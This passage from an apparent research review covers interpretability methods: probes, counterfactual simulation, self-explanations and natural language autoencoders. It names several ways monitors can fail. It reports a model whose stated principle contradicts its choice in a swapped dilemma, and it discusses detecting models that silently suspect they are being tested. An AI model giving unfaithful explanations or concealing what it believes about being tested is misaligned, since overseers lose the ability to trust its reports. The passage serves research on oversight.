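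Counterfactual simulation could work well because it uses a causal location or because it uses interventions. With Chinese names, an ordinary probe trained on the position variable scored 0.806, about halfway between the probe on the last token and counterfactual simulation, so both seem to matter. But a probe at a causal location isn't always more robust. On reworded IOI prompts, the probe on the position variable scored 0.665, lower than the 0.749 for a probe on activations outside that variable.

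### Where the advantage shrinks

Gains were largest on tasks with a well-understood algorithm. The exam questions ranged from abstract algebra to international law, and the researchers knew only how the model picks an option once it has an answer. On the original exam questions, counterfactual simulation scored 0.785, slightly less than confidence, which scored 0.810. On the reworded Harry Potter question, counterfactual simulation led by less than the variation between repeated tests.

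Value probing was generally weaker. It scored 0.611 with Chinese names, barely better than the probe on the last token. This may be because a linear classifier choosing between two values becomes more certain the further an activation lies from the boundary. If familiar prompts give −2 for "first" and 2 for "second", the classifier will label an unfamiliar prompt that gives 10 as "second" with high confidence, even though the prompt resembles neither group.

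A strong causal effect isn't enough for good predictions either. On familiar prompts, variables that passed more of the swap tests in distributed alignment search generally predicted mistakes better, but this relationship didn't hold for nearly perfect swap scores. Some representations in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted mistakes poorly on altered prompts. Huang and colleagues think the model computes these early values easily whether or not it answers correctly, so a later step can fail while the early value looks normal.

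The method also assumes that a model will probably be wrong when it doesn't use its usual mechanism. This assumption was reasonable for the altered prompts, which all kept the original task, but Rai and colleagues found variants of the same task that models seem to solve using different mechanisms. On such prompts, counterfactual simulation could wrongly predict failure. The method also requires the model's activations on each new prompt, so researchers can use it to identify answers to distrust, but not to learn in advance which kinds of prompt the model will fail on.

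### Why a probe can detect what the model doesn't use

A probe learns whatever distinguishes its training examples, which may only correlate with the property of interest. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a part-of-speech probe that succeeds by detecting how common a word is. Joshi and colleagues describe a similar problem with refusal, where an earlier layer may represent another concept that affects both the activations under study and the refusal.

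To see how this leads to failures on new data, suppose a model has one activation for how familiar a statement sounds and another for whether it is true, and answers using only the second. In the training data, true statements give (3, 1) and false ones give (−3, −1). A probe should output 1 for true and −1 for false. Many pairs of weights do this exactly, and the smallest are 0.3 and 0.1:

0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 1

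A false statement that sounds familiar might have activations (3, −1). The probe outputs 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and classifies the statement as true, while the model treats it as false. The probe relies mostly on familiarity because the familiarity activation is larger, and nothing in the training data penalises this.

Real probes for truth have failed in similar ways. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Levinstein and Herrmann found early probes didn't generalise even to negated statements. Marks and Tegmark suggested that these probes may have detected features that only correlated with truth in the training data.

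Even a probe that detects the right property may find information that the model doesn't use. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a model had to retrieve a value from its prompt and sometimes output the wrong one. On those failures, a probe on the last layer recovered the right value with 73.9% accuracy, 37 times chance. A monitor that used this probe to predict the model's output would usually be wrong in these cases, because it would predict the correct value.

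Probing can also fail to show which activations affect a model's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied networks that count objects in images. In the middle layers, patching the activations for the parts of the image that showed objects changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the last layer, probes could easily read the count from the same positions, but patching them no longer changed the answer.

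*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested how far a true-or-false probe relies on the features that drive the model's output, using a chat version of Google's open model Gemma-2-9B. It split the model's activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, then ranked them by how closely they matched the probe and, separately, by how strongly the output depended on them. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing the features that the probe shared with the model changed up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The probe therefore relied on some features that the model uses and many that have little effect on its output.

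### Probes on shifted data

Features that people can read might make probes more robust, because a person could spot and remove an irrelevant one. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 classification tasks, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they found the features whose average activation differed most between the two classes, then trained a classifier on those features alone. They compared it with ordinary classifiers, including logistic regression, trained on the full activations.

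For eight tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues built shifted test sets, for example by translating the text or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. The feature-based probes often generalised worse than logistic regression. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A feature labelled as responding to mentions of living rooms detected it almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 in French. When they translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature responded most strongly to English and not at all to French, so it depended on the language as well as the concept in its label.

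They also had a language model rank the features by relevance, then dropped the less relevant ones. On two tasks this raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the shift had lowered it, so irrelevant features accounted for only a small part of the drop. Reading the features did expose flaws in the data. In one set of human and AI-written texts, a feature for punctuation scored 0.82 because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. The ordinary classifier also responded to punctuation, so finding this flaw didn't require a sparse autoencoder.

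The largest recent comparison is *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026), which trained over 2,000 probes to predict how reliable a model's answers are. The researchers kept the test sets fixed and made the training data less and less similar to them. They scored each probe by how well it ranked answers from least to most reliable, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The table shows one of the more robust designs, a probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

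| Training data | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Several other datasets, some for the same task | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset for the same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets for a different task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| One dataset for a different task | 0.32 | 0.04 |

For short answers, the probability the model gives to its whole output scored 0.57. Only one of eleven probe-based methods beat that on shifted data, in one setting and by 0.02. For long answers, the model's confidence was no better than chance. The probes' performance also collapsed on long answers, partly because of the automatic factual-consistency score the researchers used to train them. When a language model judged the answers instead, the probes looked much more robust.

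Stacey and colleagues also found that a linear probe could do well when they trained and tested it on each dataset separately. The activations still contained information about reliability, but encoded it differently in each dataset. A probe can't adjust to this because its weights are fixed after training.

These results are compatible with Huang and colleagues' finding that confidence became much less useful on altered prompts, because the experimental designs differ. Confidence needs no training, so changing the training data can't affect it, but changing the test prompts can. Prompts also change in this way when people use a model in a new setting.

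Several other studies from 2026 found that probes relied partly on surface features.

- Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found that probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that merely sounded harmful. The same probes still worked on later versions of the models, so surviving a change of model didn't mean that they detected harm itself.
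- Probes for a language learner's proficiency lost 37.9% of their performance on new collections of texts in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), which suggests that they had learned to recognise languages and topics.
- Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes struggled with very long inputs and with conversations of several turns.

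Some probes keep working when the inputs change. *Legible Failures* (2026) studied errors in keeping track of which items in a prompt belong together. It trained a probe once, then changed the vocabulary, the distracting text or the number of competing items. In all six models and under all three changes, the probe still predicted errors better than the model's own confidence did, with an average lead of 0.100. Each change altered one thing and kept the task the same, so it was milder than a move to a different task.

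### Asking a model to explain itself

A language model can also explain its answer in words. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these explanations help a reader predict the model's other answers. The study covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Its questions each had two possible answers and came from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, staff turnover and moral dilemmas.

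1. A model answers a question, such as whether a described patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a second case from the same dataset that differs in at most two details, such as age and type of chest pain.
3. A second language model sees the first answer and predicts what the first model will say about the new case.
4. It predicts again after reading the explanation.

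They repeated this for 7,000 pairs of cases with five different predictors. To compare models that are easy and hard to predict, they measured how much of the possible improvement the explanations delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, for example, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. Explanations helped for every model, with gains of 11.0% to 36.5%. Accuracy itself rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The average gain ranged from 6.0% for moral dilemmas to 42.8% for a diabetes dataset.

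In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. The principle can't have been the reason for both choices, and a reader who believed it would have predicted the second one incorrectly. Some unpredictability comes from models giving different answers when asked the same question again, but this explains only a minority of the failures in the two models the researchers checked.

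Mayne and colleagues define a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict a model's related behaviour. An explanation could pass that test just by being sensible, even if it didn't reflect what went on inside the model. To check for this, they replaced each explanation with one written by a different model that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from other models' explanations |
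|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Every model family's own explanations did better than those from other models, which the researchers take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The effect is consistent but small, since explanations from models with no access to the original computation delivered 88% to 95% of the gain. Most of the benefit apparently comes from a sensible account of why anyone might give that answer. The rest need not come from access to the computation either, because a model's explanation and its next answer may draw on the same beliefs about heart disease.

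The researchers also tested only situations where a model had no obvious reason to hide its reasoning. They warn that an average gain isn't enough assurance when a single misleading explanation could be dangerous.

### Descriptions that rebuild an activation

Natural language autoencoders produce explanations in words directly from a model's activations. Anthropic introduced them in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). A copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a short description of it. A second copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the verbaliser when the rebuilt activation is close to the original:

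variance explained = 1 − (average squared error / average squared distance from the mean activation)

A score of 0 means the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the mean, and 1 means it rebuilds every activation exactly. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8. The training objective doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. To get readable English, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries Claude had written of the text leading up to each activation, then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from that style.

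The descriptions have helped researchers find faulty training data. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered some English prompts in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to training examples in which the prompts had been translated but the replies had not.

The researchers also tested some descriptions by intervention. Claude would normally end a couplet with "rabbit", and the description of its activations at the end of the first line mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed the description to mention a mouse, rebuilt activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activations. When they scaled the difference up enough, Claude used the new rhyme about half the time.

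Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that good reconstruction shows only that a description identifies an activation. They imagine a description that lists words which activate a state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model has chosen to break bad news gently. The listed words may be all the reconstructor needs. If someone replaced the rest with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only to the extent that the new wording changed the rebuilt activation, so the score does not measure whether the description is right about what the state does.

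*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B that supports the worry. The researchers began training with descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false. The resulting autoencoder explained 68% of the variance, against 70% for one that started from honest descriptions, although 99.3% of its claims were false or implausible. Even with the honest start, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% after the first stage of training to 7.6% at the end.

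The false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of each description, which concerns that last word, explained 67% of the variance, so a few accurate words may account for most of the reconstruction. This was a small model with limited training data. Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 described the text much more accurately, and 64% of its claims about themes and 24% of its claims about details were correct. Yet it explained less of the variance (61%), so in both cases the quality of the reconstruction is a poor guide to whether the descriptions are true.

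Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions often contain made-up claims, and they treat the descriptions as hypotheses to check by other means. They found that deleting a single true claim from a description usually harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But they tested this only on claims about the text, which anyone can verify by reading it, and not on claims about what the model is thinking.

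The most important use so far is detecting when a model suspects that it is being tested but doesn't mention it. The researchers predicted that making the prompts more realistic would reduce references to testing in the descriptions, and it did. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference, but point out that a state which registered only artificial wording would change in the same way. To distinguish such a state from suspicion of being tested, someone would need an artificially worded prompt that the model believes is real, and nobody can observe what it believes.

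### Prediction as evidence of faithfulness

An explanation can predict a model's behaviour well without being faithful. A model's confidence, for example, often predicts its mistakes but doesn't show how the model reached an answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights punctuation whenever the answer is wrong, and those highlights would also predict mistakes very well.

A comparison with someone who doesn't know the mechanism is more informative. For example, most of the apparent benefit of self-explanations disappears when they are compared with explanations written by another model. The tests that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used to track progress have a similar limit, because a language model that read only the original prompt would probably do well on them. Knowing the mechanism did make a large difference in the names task, where the rivals scored 0.607 and 0.767 against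 0.997.

Unlike the other methods, counterfactual simulation also gets its score by copying a variable into other prompts and checking that the answer changes as the algorithm implies. A direction that merely correlated with mistakes would usually fail this check. However, distributed alignment search can find directions that control the output when copied but don't play that role in normal operation. Testing how well a direction predicts mistakes may help rule out these directions, since an artificial connection has no particular reason to fail when the model does. Huang and colleagues similarly suggest choosing between variables with equally good swap scores by how well they predict mistakes.
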